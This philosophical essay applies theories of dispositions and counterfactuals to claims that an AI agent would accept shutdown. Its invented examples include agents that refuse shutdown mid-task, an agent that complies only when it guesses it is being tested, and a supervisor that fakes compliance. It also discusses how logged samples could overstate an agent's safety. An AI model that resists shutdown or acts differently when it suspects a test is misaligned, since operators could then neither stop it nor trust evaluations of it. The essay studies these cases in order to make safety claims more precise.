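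The simplest solution is to put the chance into the consequent, as in "if an operator asked, there would be a 99% chance that the agent would accept." This is true on Lewis's account, and on Stalnaker's however we break the tie, because the chance just before the draw is the same in w1 and w1′. Hájek also accepts such counterfactuals. In the form we filled in earlier, the response r becomes "gives response r with a chance of at least 99%".

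An operator can use this version to plan, although she can't use it to tell whether the system will refuse a particular request. If she sends 100 independent requests a month, she should expect at least one refusal in 63% of months.

The result depends heavily on whether the draws are independent. If a single draw each morning instead settled how the agent would treat every request that day, the chance that it would accept all 1,000 of the day's requests would be 99%. Assuming independence can also make an agent look safer than it is. If its refusals were independent, it would refuse three requests in a row only once in a million times. But the agent's first refusal becomes part of the text it reads, which could make a second one more likely. A claim about repeated requests therefore needs its own probability.

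### Morgenbesser's coin

Sometimes the random draw has already happened, and we want to know whether it would have come out the same way if something else had been different. The standard example comes from the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Loewenstein's *Morgenbesser's Coin* uses a version in which pressing a button sends a photon towards two slits. The coin lands heads if the photon enters the left slit and tails if it enters the right one. Each outcome has a chance of 0.5, however and whenever someone presses the button. Lucky bets on tails, Susan presses the button, and the coin lands heads. If Lucky had bet on heads, would he have won?

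Most people say yes, so they keep the actual outcome in the world where Lucky bets differently. Lewis's criteria don't explain why we should. He noticed that approximate match seems to matter here but not in other cases, and wrote that he would like to know why. The usual explanation is that we keep whatever doesn't causally depend on the supposed change, and Lucky's bet had no effect on the photon. But then we need to understand causation to evaluate counterfactuals, so we can't define causation in terms of counterfactuals, as Lewis hoped to do.

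Loewenstein suspects that most people are wrong. If Lucky had bet on heads, history would have been different from that moment on, and a fair draw could then have gone either way. We may think otherwise because chance is rarely so obvious in everyday life.

Suppose next that Lucky had pressed the button instead of Susan. It seems false that the coin would still have landed heads. Yet who presses the button makes no difference to the chance of heads, so Loewenstein argues that, on the usual explanation, we would wrongly keep the outcome here too. Bennett avoids this by keeping an outcome only if the same causal chain leads to it. That gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but Loewenstein considers it ad hoc.

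Both kinds of case can arise with the agent. Suppose an operator asks it to shut down, and it accepts. "If she had bet a colleague that it would accept, she would have won" is like Lucky's bet. "If she had worded the request differently, it would still have accepted" is more like Lucky pressing the button, because the agent would have had to read the new wording and draw a new reply. But the sampler's random numbers need not depend on the wording, so we could keep the same numbers and see what reply they produce with the new wording.

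### Replaying the luck or drawing again

Chatzi and colleagues do this with the Gumbel-max trick. For each token, the sampler takes the logarithm of the token's probability and adds a random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which is shaped like a lopsided bell. It then picks the token with the highest total. Each token is still picked with the probability the model gave it, but all the randomness now comes from numbers that the computer can reproduce. To find out how the model would have continued from a different text, they run it on that text with the same random numbers.

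*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model of sampling, but starts from an output and infers which random numbers could have produced it. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) studies student writing by replaying recorded random numbers after a change to the model's input.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, defends a much easier method, the "simple semantics". To find out what a model might have said in reply to another prompt, we send it that prompt and let it draw afresh. Beckers treats the draw as pure chance, with no hidden numbers behind it. Every token in the reply depends on the whole prompt, so what the model drew after one prompt tells us nothing about what it would draw after another. (If the supposed prompt is the actual one, the answer is simply what the model actually said.)

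Suppose an agent answers a request with a single token, "accept" or "refuse". It had a 0.6 chance of accepting the request it received, and it accepted. With a different wording, the chance would have been 0.7. On the simple semantics, the probability that it would have accepted the other wording is 0.7.

On the Gumbel method, the probability that the agent would also have accepted with the other wording is 1. With the actual wording, the agent refuses only if the random number for "refuse" exceeds the one for "accept" by more than ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. It accepted, so the difference was no more than that. With the other wording, a refusal would need a difference of more than ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the same random numbers lead to acceptance again.

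This is an example of counterfactual stability. A different outcome can replace the actual one only if changing the prompt multiplies its probability by a larger factor than it does the probability of the actual outcome. Here the change multiplies the probability of acceptance by 1.17 and that of refusal by 0.75.

Beckers shows that we can also impose stability without any Gumbel numbers, by excluding the outcomes it forbids and scaling up the probabilities of the rest. The three methods give these probabilities of acceptance with the other wording:

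| What the agent actually did | Simple semantics | Gumbel-max | Stability imposed directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (60% of runs) | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Refused (40% of runs) | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Average over all runs | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 |

The figure is 0.25 because 40 runs in 100 end in refusal with the actual wording and 30 with the other, so changing the wording would turn only 10 of the 40 refusals into acceptances. The last column shows that imposing stability directly can distort acceptance rates estimated from logs, giving 88% for a wording that the agent accepts 70% of the time.

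When there are more than two possible replies, the Gumbel method also relies on assumptions that stability doesn't require. In an example that Beckers takes from other researchers, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second one occurs. The hypothetical change makes the probabilities 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The simple semantics gives 0.4 and 0.6 for the first and third outcomes, which satisfies stability. The Gumbel method gives 0.35 and 0.65, and Beckers argues that nothing in the actual observation justifies the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that two causal models can predict the same effects for every intervention but give different counterfactuals. They defend their choice of Gumbel noise mainly by citing its established role in research on decision-making.

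We could instead replay the random numbers the computer actually used. Beckers objects that the answer would then depend on irrelevant details. If the program takes its starting number from the clock, the agent might have accepted the other wording on Tuesday but not on Wednesday.

The simple semantics is better for safety claims, which are about how the agent would respond to requests that nobody has sent. One lucky draw doesn't make the next one more likely to be lucky. The Gumbel method lets that luck affect its answer because, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out, it always raises the probability of the token that the model actually produced. A company that had logged a single acceptance could use the method to report that the agent would certainly have accepted a different wording, even though 30% of such requests would fail. The simple semantics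 is also easier for outsiders to apply, because they only need to be able to prompt the agent. The Gumbel method requires control over the sampler, which the most popular commercial models don't offer.

Reusing the same random draw makes more sense after an incident. Suppose the agent refused and the operators want to know whether the other wording would have prevented that refusal. The simple semantics gives a 70% chance that it would have, but much of that comes from drawing again, which could have helped with the original wording too. The Gumbel method's 25% estimates the effect of the wording itself, if we accept the method's assumption that the other wording would never have turned an acceptance into a refusal.

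## When the request itself would change the system

The simple conditional analysis treats a request as a way of finding out what an agent is like, which works only if the request doesn't change the agent before it answers. But a request could give the agent a disposition it lacked or remove one it had. The philosopher C. B. Martin called anything that changes a disposition in this way a fink. Many philosophers think the examples he published in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994) refute the simple analysis.

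### The electro-fink

A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Hájek quotes Martin's original case in *Minkish dispositions*. A dead wire is connected to a machine, the electro-fink, which detects when a conductor touches the wire and makes it live for as long as the contact lasts. Nothing touches the wire at noon.

The simple analysis says that the wire is disposed to conduct exactly when it would conduct if touched. This combines two claims, and the machine is a counterexample to each:

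- **If it would conduct, it is disposed to.** A touch at noon would make the dead wire live, so the wire would conduct. But nothing touches it, so it stays dead and has no such disposition.
- **If it is disposed to conduct, it would.** The machine can also run on a reverse cycle, attached to a live wire that it makes dead at the first touch. The wire is live at noon, but it would not conduct if touched.

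Some finks are everyday devices. Lewis points out in *Finkish Dispositions* that a fast circuit breaker has the same effect as the reverse cycle. Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, describe a fire that would burn the house down if it got too hot, except that a heat detector would trigger a sprinkler to put it out first.

### Two constructed agents

Both patterns could occur in an AI agent. The two cases below are invented, but neither changes the agent's behaviour in the five worlds.

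In the first case, the agent normally runs on a model that refuses every shutdown request. The provider has a router, a program that decides which model handles each message. The router sends certain shutdown requests, including the routine one in w1, to a second model, which complies and handles the rest of the session. "The agent would accept if asked" is true today, but only because the request would bring in the second model. Until then, the agent is like the dead wire, because it still runs on the model that refuses.

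In the second case, the agent is ready to accept shutdown in the middle of a task because a note in its context, the text it reads before each reply, tells it to. In w3, the long task that began at 11:30 has almost filled the context by noon. When the request arrives, the memory software makes room by deleting the oldest text, including the note, and the agent refuses. This case has the same structure as the live wire on the reverse cycle. In w1 there is no long task, so the note survives. In w4 the operator's remark about priority serves the same purpose as the lost note.

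An observer of w3 sees only a refusal, which would look the same if the agent had never been willing to stop mid-task. But an agent that was never willing needs new training or instructions, while this one needs software that doesn't delete the note.

### The sorcerer's glass

A defender of the simple analysis can reply that a wire with a fink attached is no longer live or dead in the ordinary way. Lewis answers with a sorcerer who is fond of a particular fragile glass. The sorcerer does nothing to it, but he has resolved that if anyone strikes it, he will immediately cast a spell to make it sturdy before it can break. The glass would therefore not break if struck. Yet it is an exact duplicate of the other glasses from the same production line, which are certainly fragile.

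The argument assumes that dispositions are intrinsic, so that exact duplicates under the same laws of nature have the same dispositions. If so, the sorcerer's glass, like the others, is disposed to break when struck and not to become sturdy. The protective disposition belongs to the sorcerer. Lewis also gives a more ordinary example. Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but his very large brother is neither. Anyone who bothers Willie will regret it because of his brother's disposition, not Willie's.

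Two copies of a model's weights are nearly exact duplicates. Suppose one company runs the first model behind the router and another company runs it without one. If dispositions are intrinsic, the weights have the same dispositions at both companies, and neither copy is disposed to accept shutdown. The two services are not duplicates, because only one contains a router and a second model. So "the service would accept" can be true at the first company and false at the second, but the first company can't attribute the acceptance to the first model's dispositions, because it depends on the router and the second model.

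The answer therefore depends on what x, the system, includes. Handfield and Bird make the same point about a nuclear pile with a fail-safe mechanism that drops moderating rods into the uranium when radiation rises. The uranium is disposed to melt down. So is the combination of uranium and raised rods, though only finkishly, because the mechanism would lower the rods. The combination of uranium, rods and mechanism is not disposed to melt down at all. For the routine request in w1, the possibilities are:

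| What x includes | Disposed to accept? | Would it accept if asked? |
|---|---|---|
| The first model's weights | No | No, because the request goes to the other model |
| The agent's session, on whichever model the router supplies | No | Yes |
| The whole service, with the router and both models | Yes | Yes |

The simple analysis fails only in the middle row. The case in that row is a fink only if a session can survive a change of model. Otherwise, the second model responds in the agent's place, and the case is a mimic.

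### Are dispositions always intrinsic?

Some dispositions seem to depend on a thing's surroundings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sydney Shoemaker's example of a key that is disposed to open his front door. If he changed the lock, the key would lose that disposition without itself changing. Jennifer McKitrick gives weight, vulnerability and visibility as other examples.

An agent that checks signatures is in the same position as the door key. Suppose it is disposed to accept shutdown requests from the company's operators, and the company gives them new signing keys without telling the agent. The agent hasn't changed, but it will now reject the operators' requests. One can reply, as philosophers have about the door key, that the agent was only ever disposed to accept requests signed with the old keys, and still is. That reply is a good reason to name the signature in the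 stimulus. It doesn't help with "safe to switch off", which is more like "vulnerable" because it depends on whether anyone can reach the switch.

Hájek rejects Lewis's assumption. He says that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light but a duplicate in a vacuum is not. He agrees that the sorcerer's glass is fragile, but denies that it is "disposed to break when struck", and criticizes philosophers for treating the two as equivalent. He recommends adding the environment either to the stimulus or to the thing that has the disposition. For shutdown, this means either saying "if asked while running behind this router" or making the claim about the whole service.

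Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen also defend the simple analysis. On their view, the protected glass is disposed to break only when struck without the sorcerer or anything else interfering. *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* objects that nobody can complete this list of exclusions without relying on the idea of fragility itself. The objection also matters in practice, because an operator learns very little from "The agent accepts shutdown unless something interferes" without knowing what could interfere.

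### Shutdowns that stop halfway

Lewis considers an objection about timing. If the disposition lasted even briefly after the stimulus arrived, both would be present at once, so the response should follow. If it vanished instantly, the case would involve causation without delay, and our intuitions about something so strange may be unreliable. A fink could instead detect the stimulus in advance, but ordinary counterfactuals hold the past fixed, which seems to leave out whatever would have signaled that the stimulus was coming.

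Lewis replies that many responses take time. Tiny cracks have to spread before a glass breaks, for example. If the disposition disappears during the process, the process stops, so nothing has to be instantaneous. Lewis therefore changes Martin's example so that the response is a current strong and long enough to electrocute someone. A circuit breaker can interrupt that partway through, so the machine only has to be quick. The wire's disposition to *begin* conducting is not finkish, because the current does start.

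Shutting down takes several steps, so it can fail in the same way. Suppose the context in w3 has just enough room for the request:

1. The request arrives at noon, and the agent starts to check the signature.
2. The result of the check enters the context, and the memory software deletes the note to make room for it.
3. The agent reads its context, finds a genuine request but no instruction to stop mid-task, and goes back to work.

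This agent is disposed to begin the procedure and would do so. It is also disposed to finish, but that disposition is finkish. An evaluator who stops watching after the signature check will think that the shutdown is going well. Biyani and colleagues found that agents do sometimes turn back at this point, though their results don't show that the check causes this.

The rule about holding the past fixed also allows some warnings. In w1 the operator changes her mind at 11:59 and then has to log in and type. If her login reset the agent's memory, the note could be gone before her request arrived, without any backtracking.

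Sometimes the response needs two parties. Suppose the agent issues a stop command and a supervising program carries it out, but a shutdown request causes the supervisor to restart and lose the command. On Lewis's account, the supervisor's disposition is finkish and the agent's is not, even though the restart always prevents the agent's disposition from manifesting. He says the same about Saul Kripke's "killer yellow", an imaginary shade that instantly kills anyone who sees it. A disc of that colour can still be disposed to produce sensations of yellow, because it is the viewer that changes.

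### Lewis's reformed analysis

When a fragile glass is struck and breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, presumably its molecular structure, together cause the breaking. Lewis calls such a property a causal basis. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued that every disposition has one. In a deterministic world, if a knock is bound to break an object, then the knock and some property of the object must together be sufficient for the breaking. The same disposition can have different bases in different things, as when one agent accepts shutdown because of its training and another because of a note.

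Lewis's analysis says that a thing has a disposition when it has a suitable basis. In full, x is disposed at time t to give response r to stimulus s if and only if there is an intrinsic property B, which x has at t, and a time t′ later than t, such that:

- if x underwent s at t and kept B until t′,
- then s and x's having B would together be an *x-complete* cause of x's giving r.

A cause is x-complete if it includes every intrinsic property of x that helps produce the response, though it may leave out things outside x. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a simpler version, in which x must have an intrinsic property B such that, if the stimulus occurred and x kept B for long enough, the stimulus and x's having B would together cause the response.

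The important change is the supposition that x keeps B. If someone struck the sorcerer's glass, it would lose its fragile structure, but if someone struck it *and it kept that structure*, it would break. Both counterfactuals can be true because the longer antecedent takes us to a more distant world, as in a Sobel sequence.

Requiring B to be a cause excludes irrelevant properties, such as the colour of a glass that would become fragile when struck. We can't simplify further by holding everything inside x fixed, because a glass whose interior stayed exactly the same when struck couldn't vibrate or crack, so it would never break. Similarly, an agent whose context couldn't change could never read the request.

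In the case of the agent with the note, x includes the context but not the memory software. B is the property of having the note, along with weights and a control loop that act on it. If an operator asked the agent to shut down mid-task and it kept B until its process ended, the request and B would together cause it to shut down. The agent is therefore disposed today to accept shutdown mid-task, although it would refuse if asked.

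In the router case, x is the agent's session. If the session kept the first model's weights, it would refuse, so those weights can't be the basis. But the agent also has a loop that ends its process when a model issues a stop command. If a request came, the router would bring in the second model, which would issue the command, and the loop would end the process. The request and the loop would both be causes of the shutdown, so the simpler version wrongly counts the agent as disposed to accept shutdown. The exact version doesn't, because the shutdown would also depend on the second model's weights, which the session would have by then but lacks now. Lewis added the x-complete clause to handle a similar case, which he credits to Martin, where a glass has half of a basis and would gain the other half when struck.

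Lewis also describes a glass that would lose one basis for fragility when struck and immediately gain another. The simple analysis correctly classifies the glass as fragile, since it would break if struck. But the breaking would not show the fragility that the glass has now. Suppose the first model were also disposed to shut down when asked, and the router still sent the request to the second model. A long record of successful shutdowns would then be evidence only about the second model.

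Chance is a problem even for the exact version. Hájek points out that nothing can cause an event that doesn't happen. If a glass has a 90% chance of breaking and survives a blow, nothing caused it to break, yet it was fragile. Likewise, if an agent has a 99% chance of accepting and happens to refuse, nothing caused it to accept, yet it was disposed to. As before, the best repair seems to be to put the chance into the response. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson similarly define the basis of a probabilistic disposition as whatever, together with the stimulus, is sufficient for the relevant chance.

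The analysis was not designed for things that block or imitate a response without changing its basis. For finks, it is mainly useful for diagnosis. An engineer can learn from it that the agent already has what it needs to stop mid-task and that she should protect the note. An operator who needs the agent to stop at noon should still rely on the plain counterfactual, according to which the agent won't stop.

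### When the fink is part of the system

A customer who buys the agent as a single product would probably count the memory software as part of it. On that view, the fink is inside the system, and philosophers disagree about whether a fink can be internal to the thing it affects.

Handfield and Bird imagine that the sorcerer, to be safe, enchants the glass in advance, giving it an intrinsic property that would destroy its fragile structure if anyone struck it. They say this glass is not fragile. By the same reasoning, the agent with its memory software is not disposed to accept mid-task.

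Kittle (2015), in *Powers opposed and intrinsic finks*, discusses an opposing example from Randolph Clarke. A strong man acquires an intrinsic property that drains his strength whenever he touches something heavy, but he still seems to be strong when he isn't touching anything. Choi replies that this kind of reasoning would also imply that aluminium is disposed to rust, which we don't say it is. Aluminium has the sort of structure that makes metals rust, but it forms a protective layer of oxide.

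Lauren Ashwell argues that anyone who accepts finks at all should accept internal ones, and that ruling them out conflicts with the idea that ordinary dispositions are intrinsic. Suppose two copies of the agent both include the memory software, but an outside program next to one of them would freeze that software if a request arrived. That copy would keep the note and accept the request. If an internal fink removes a disposition only when it would actually operate, the two copies have different dispositions despite being identical inside. Handfield and Bird could avoid this by saying that both copies lack the disposition, but then the copy that would accept would do so only because of the outside program.

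Lewis's analysis allows internal finks. He accepts that a glass can be disposed both to break if struck and not to break if struck, as long as one of the dispositions is finkish. Likewise, the note would dispose the agent to accept mid-task, and the software that deletes the note would dispose the agent to refuse.

Kittle suggests that opposite dispositions can coexist if neither has to take effect every time. Suppose that, out of ten mid-task requests, the software deletes the note in the two where the task is unusually long, and the agent accepts the other eight. We can then reasonably say that the agent is disposed to accept and that its own software sometimes prevents this. If the note disappeared every time, Kittle's proposal would give us no reason to say the agent had that disposition.

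For a safety claim about a complete product, Handfield and Bird's answer is better. A customer who reads that the agent is "disposed to accept shutdown in mid-task" will expect it to stop when she asks, so the claim would mislead her if her request removed that disposition.

### Listing what the request would alter

Finks can be found by tracing the effects of a request. The operator writes down everything that would change between its arrival and the end of the agent's process, including changes that other programs make. For each change, she asks whether the agent's acceptance depends on it. For the two constructed agents, the list might begin like this:

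| What the request would alter | Does acceptance depend on it? | Is it part of the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| The router moves the session to the second model | Yes | The session is, but the router isn't |
| The memory software deletes the oldest text | Yes, if the text includes the note | The context is, and the software may be |
| The signature check adds its result to the context | Yes, if this pushes out the note | Yes |
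| The server adds the request to its message log | No | No |

Each "yes" in the middle column marks a possible fink. The operator can ask what the agent would do if the request left that one thing unchanged. If the answer changes from "refuse" to "accept", the request would remove a readiness the agent has now. If it changes from "accept" to "refuse", the readiness would come from the request.

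## When something blocks or imitates the response

Something can interfere with an agent's response to a request even if the request leaves the agent's dispositions unchanged. In Mark Johnston's standard example, from 1992, packing inside a fragile glass would stop it from breaking if someone struck it, but the glass is still fragile. The packing is a mask, because it would block the response without removing the disposition. Alexander Bird calls such things antidotes, since they break the causal chain between stimulus and response. For example, a poison is still poisonous when the person who swallowed it has also taken the antidote.

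A mimic would produce the response although the disposition is absent. Lewis's example is a man who tears up styrofoam dishes when he hears someone strike them. In *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, Schlosser repeats Handfield and Bird's example of an iron cooking pot attached to a grenade with a sensitive detonator. The pot would break if someone struck it, but it isn't fragile.

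Finks differ from masks because they change the disposition itself. Turyn argues in *On dispositional masks* that we need the distinction to explain what happened and predict what will happen next. A glass that survived a blow because of its packing will probably break next time if someone takes the packing out, but taking it out makes no difference if the glass survived because a sorcerer made it sturdy.

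### Three more invented agents

None of the following agents is the one in the five worlds, and nobody asks any of them to shut down today.

If the blocked agent read a shutdown request, it would immediately issue a stop command, but the tool that carries out the command has crashed, so its process would keep running. "It would shut down if asked" is therefore false. Whether this is a case of masking depends on whether the tool is part of the agent. When we filled in the claim about the running agent, we counted its tools as part of x. If the broken tool is part of the agent, then the agent as a whole can't shut down, and it has no such disposition to mask. Similarly, Turyn says that a glass is disposed to break when dropped, but the glass and its bubble wrap together are not. To make this a case of masking, we assume the stop tool belongs to the server.

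The killed agent refuses every request to stop, but a supervising program reads its replies and kills the process when it sees a refusal. "It would stop running if asked" is therefore true only because of the supervisor, a mimic. We specified the response as "ends its own process", which already excludes this case. It might not exclude a program that spots the request and writes a stop command into the agent's output before the model can reply, in which case the log would show the agent ending its own process.

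The test-guessing agent accepts a request only if it judges that the situation is a test. Models can sometimes detect tests, so this case is plausible.

### Is compliance in a test a mimic?

There is some reason to call this a case of imitation. The same agent would refuse if we removed the signs of a test, just as the pot would survive a blow if we removed the grenade.

But the grenade breaks the pot by its own force, whereas the signs of a test only give the agent information, and the agent's own weights produce the response. If depending on such information made a case a mimic, an agent that accepts only requests with a valid signature would be one too. The test-guessing agent is better described as having a real but narrower disposition to accept shutdown when asked during what it takes to be a test.

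One could still take "accepting" to mean stopping *because the operator asked*. An agent that stops to do well on a test would then not be accepting. This is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes the claim depend on the agent's reasons, which are much harder to check than whether it stops.

The narrower disposition also has the odd consequence that "it would accept if asked" can be true on one day and false on another. Suppose the nearest request today is an unexplained one during routine maintenance, which looks very much like a drill. The test-guessing agent would take it for a test and accept, so the claim is true. On a day when a fault has obviously caused trouble, the request would look serious, and the agent would refuse.

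The label affects what an engineer does next. If she thinks she has found a mimic, she will remove the signs of a test from the environment. That will give her more accurate results, but it won't make the agent more willing to stop.

### Why keeping the causal basis does not help

Lewis's reformed analysis handles finks by supposing that the object keeps the causal basis of its disposition. This doesn't help with masks, which don't change that basis. The packed glass would keep its molecular structure when struck and still not break. The blocked agent would keep its weights, instructions and control loop, and its process would keep running. The analysis therefore wrongly implies that neither has the disposition.

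The analysis makes the opposite mistake with mimics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the styrofoam dish has a microstructure that produces a distinctive sound when someone strikes it. The sound would alert the man who hates styrofoam, and he would break the dish. Because the dish would keep this microstructure, which would help cause the breaking, the analysis counts the dish as disposed to break.

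Even more strangely, the analysis counts the killed agent as disposed to stop when asked, because the request and the agent's unwillingness would together cause it to stop running, since the supervisor kills it for refusing. The causal basis of this supposed disposition is whatever makes the agent refuse. Requiring an x-complete cause doesn't change this result, because such a cause can leave out the supervisor.

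### Writing the exceptions into the claim

Lewis thought that such cases show only that we have described the stimulus or the response too loosely. We can say that the glass is disposed to break when struck *without packing*. We can also say that breaking, in the sense that matters for fragility, has to happen through the direct and standard process by which fragile things break, which doesn't involve the man who hates styrofoam.

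For shutdown, we could redefine the stimulus as "a request arrives while the server's stop tool is working" and the response as "the agent reads the request and issues the stop command itself". The blocked agent then has the disposition and the killed agent lacks it, as we wanted.

This works for any interference that someone has thought of. But as Turyn points out, following Stephen Mumford, infinitely many things could mask a disposition, so nobody can list them all. A general clause such as "under ideal conditions" covers too much. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman object that even a sheet of paper would break when dropped if conditions were ideal for its breaking. Similarly, an agent that refuses nearly every request would accept one under ideal conditions for accepting. The alternative clause "other things being equal" may mean only that the agent would accept unless it didn't.

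Turyn adds that people ascribe dispositions without being so specific. It seems true that a glass is disposed to break when dropped in an ordinary kitchen, whether or not anyone has wrapped it. And if the laws of nature involve chance, even a complete description of the circumstances may not determine what happens. An agent with a 1% chance of refusing could refuse even if nothing interfered, so there would be no exception to specify.

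Lewis also has trouble reconciling this answer with what he says about finks. His argument from the sorcerer's glass assumed that exact duplicates have the same dispositions. But suppose the packed glass is disposed to break only when struck without packing, not simply when struck. An exact duplicate with no packing around it is surely disposed to break when struck, so the two exact duplicates would have different dispositions.

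### Was the simple analysis right all along?

Choi and Gundersen avoid this inconsistency by letting dispositions depend on a thing's surroundings in every case. They say that the packed glass, like the sorcerer's, is disposed to break when struck without the interference, but not disposed to break when struck. The simple conditional analysis gives the right result for both dispositions. They treat finks, masks and mimics in the same way, while Lewis needs a separate device for each.

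They would say that the blocked agent is not disposed to shut down when asked and that the killed agent is disposed to stop. These are the right answers for someone who only wants to know what would happen at noon. Choi still accepts that the styrofoam dish isn't *fragile*, because fragility requires a particular kind of process. He could similarly say that the killed agent is disposed to stop but isn't obedient.

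The first objection is the argument from duplicates. Suppose we copy the blocked agent, bit for bit, onto a server with a working stop tool. Choi and Gundersen must say that the copy is disposed to shut down when asked and the original is not. Choi concedes in *Improving Bird's Antidotes* (2003) that Bird's cases would succeed against the conditional analysis if dispositions were intrinsic. He can reply that they aren't, and we have already seen some that don't seem to be, such as a key's disposition to open a door. But an engineer who hears that the original has lost its disposition to accept shutdown could be misled into looking for a difference between two identical agents.

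Manley and Wasserman raise a second objection in *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), which they call the problem of Achilles' heels. A concrete block might be so sturdy that it would shatter only if it landed on one particular corner at exactly the right angle. If it happened to be hanging so that it would land that way if it fell today, the simple analysis would imply that this sturdy block is disposed to break when dropped. Choi and Gundersen can't exclude a mask or mimic here, because there isn't one, and the problem comes from an unusual instance of the stimulus itself.

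An agent could also have the opposite sort of Achilles' heel, one that makes it look safe. Suppose it refuses every shutdown request except one with the exact words "Routine maintenance is starting. Please shut down." If the operator types those words in the closest world where they ask for shutdown, closest-world semantics counts the agent as disposed to accept shutdown when asked. Relying on this would be unsafe, because the agent would refuse if an operator used different words.

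### Hájek's minkish dispositions

Hájek agrees with Choi and Gundersen about finks but thinks the simple analysis still fails, because a thing can have a disposition and yet *might* not give the response when the stimulus occurs. He calls such dispositions "minkish". A disposition can be minkish because the response is a matter of chance, or because the stimulus could occur in different ways. For example, a blow might land on a glass's one tough spot. He suspects that most fragile glasses are minkishly fragile.

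On the simple analysis, anything disposed to break when struck must break if it is struck, and Choi counts this as an advantage. Hájek replies with a glass that is certain to shatter if struck anywhere but one point, where it would shatter with probability 1 but without an absolute guarantee. On Choi's view this glass is not disposed to break when struck, which Hájek finds objectionable. By the same standard, an agent that refused one shutdown request in a billion would not be disposed to accept shutdown. Excluding cases of interference could not help, because nothing interferes with the agent when it refuses.

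Hájek shows that adding "probably" to the claim that a thing would give the response doesn't always repair it. Suppose a glass is almost certain to break if a blow misses its tough spot, but has almost no chance of breaking if the blow lands there. Even if nine blows in ten would miss the spot, it is false that the glass would have a high chance of breaking if struck, because the blow might land on the spot and the chance would then be low.

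This limits the earlier advice to put the chance into the consequent. "If an operator asked, there would be a 99% chance of acceptance" is fine when the agent is equally likely to accept all the closest requests. If it has a 99% chance of accepting some and a 40% chance of accepting others, no single figure can go in the consequent. We need a way to consider different kinds of request together.

### Habits and proportions

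Michael Fara's 2005 proposal uses habitual sentences, such as "the bus stops here when someone rings the bell", which can be true even if the bus sometimes fails to stop. Roughly, a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if, because of an intrinsic property, it gives that response when the stimulus occurs, with "gives" understood habitually.

The habitual reading suits the blocked agent if the stop tool rarely fails. We can say that the agent shuts down when asked and treat today as an exception. But an operator can't learn from the habitual sentence how many exceptions to expect, or whether they all come in emergencies. Permanent mimics may also be a problem, because if the supervisor is always there, "this agent stops when asked" sounds true even though the agent's own refusals are part of the reason it stops.

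Manley and Wasserman appeal to a proportion instead of a habit, holding that a thing is disposed to give a response to a stimulus if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the cases where the stimulus occurs. Each case is a scenario that specifies everything causally relevant to the response. For a falling glass, this includes the height of the fall, the hardness of the floor and even the laws of nature. Context helps determine what proportion is suitable, and it need not be more than half. Hájek notes that we might say rattlesnakes are disposed to attack when provoked even if they usually don't.

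We can apply this to the agent in the running example, using the chances from the causal model. Of 1,000 situations in which an operator asks it to shut down, 900 are routine and 100 follow a fault. The agent accepts 891 of the routine requests (99%) and 40 of the others (40%), for a total of 931, or 93.1%. If a suitable proportion is 90% or more, the agent is disposed to accept shutdown when asked.

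That calculation weights every situation equally. Someone who cares equally about the two *kinds* of request could instead average 99% and 40%, which gives 69.5%. The agent then fails the 90% standard, although nothing about it has changed.

In general, if fault-driven requests get a share q of the total weight, the acceptance rate is 0.99 − 0.59q. The figures from the causal model and the orderings of worlds correspond to different values of q:

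| Weighting | Share given to fault-driven requests | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Only the closest requests, with the past held fixed | 0% | 99% |
| Unannounced drills on random days | 2% | 97.8% |
| All 1,000 situations equally | 10% | 93.1% |
| Both kinds of request equally | 50% | 69.5% |
| Requests as they occur in the company's logs | About 65% | 60.8% |
| Only the likeliest reason for a request | 100% | 40% |

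The choice of similarity ordering therefore remains, now as a choice of weights. Holding the past fixed gives all the weight to routine requests like the one in w1, and backtracking gives it all to requests like the one in w2. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a related objection to the account, that these proportions are extremely hard to make sense of when closeness to the actual world and the context are both supposed to affect the weights.

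Proportions have the advantage of allowing comparisons between agents. A counterfactual is true, false or indeterminate of an agent, but one agent can accept in a larger proportion of cases than another. These comparisons still depend on the weights. Suppose a second agent accepts 90% of requests of each kind. The first agent's proportion is higher when the 1,000 situations count equally (93.1%) but lower when the two kinds count equally (69.5%). The second agent has the higher proportion when fault-driven requests get more than about 15% of the weight.

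Reporting the two rates separately is usually better for a safety claim. An operator who knows that the agent accepts 99% of routine requests and 40% of fault-driven ones can apply her own weights. If she sees only the combined 93.1%, she can't recover the 40%.

### What the proportion account does with interference

Masks and mimics don't refute the proportion account as long as the situations in which they occur carry little weight. If the server's stop tool fails in 5% of the 1,000 situations, regardless of the kind of request, acceptance falls from 93.1% to about 88.4%, which may still be a suitable proportion. The killed agent would keep running in every situation without a supervisor, so if those situations carry most of the weight, it isn't disposed to stop when asked.

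But if we count only situations like the agent's present surroundings, the account gives the same answers as the simple analysis. The blocked agent shuts down in no situation at a company where the stop tool never works, and the killed agent stops in every situation where the supervisor is running. To avoid this, we have to include situations unlike the present ones and decide how many to include.

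The phrase "would do so" also causes trouble when real chance is involved. If the agent's random numbers come from an ordinary program, a completely specific case includes those numbers and settles whether the agent accepts. If they came from a truly random process, Hájek would say that "it would accept" is false in every case with any chance of refusal, so the agent would count as accepting in 0% of those cases. We avoided this by averaging the chances of acceptance, which is sensible but departs slightly from Manley and Wasserman's definition.

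There are also infinitely many ways to drop a glass, and it is unclear how to compare the sizes of infinite sets of cases. An agent that can read only a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs, but nearly all of them are gibberish, so counting them equally would reveal little about the requests people actually send.

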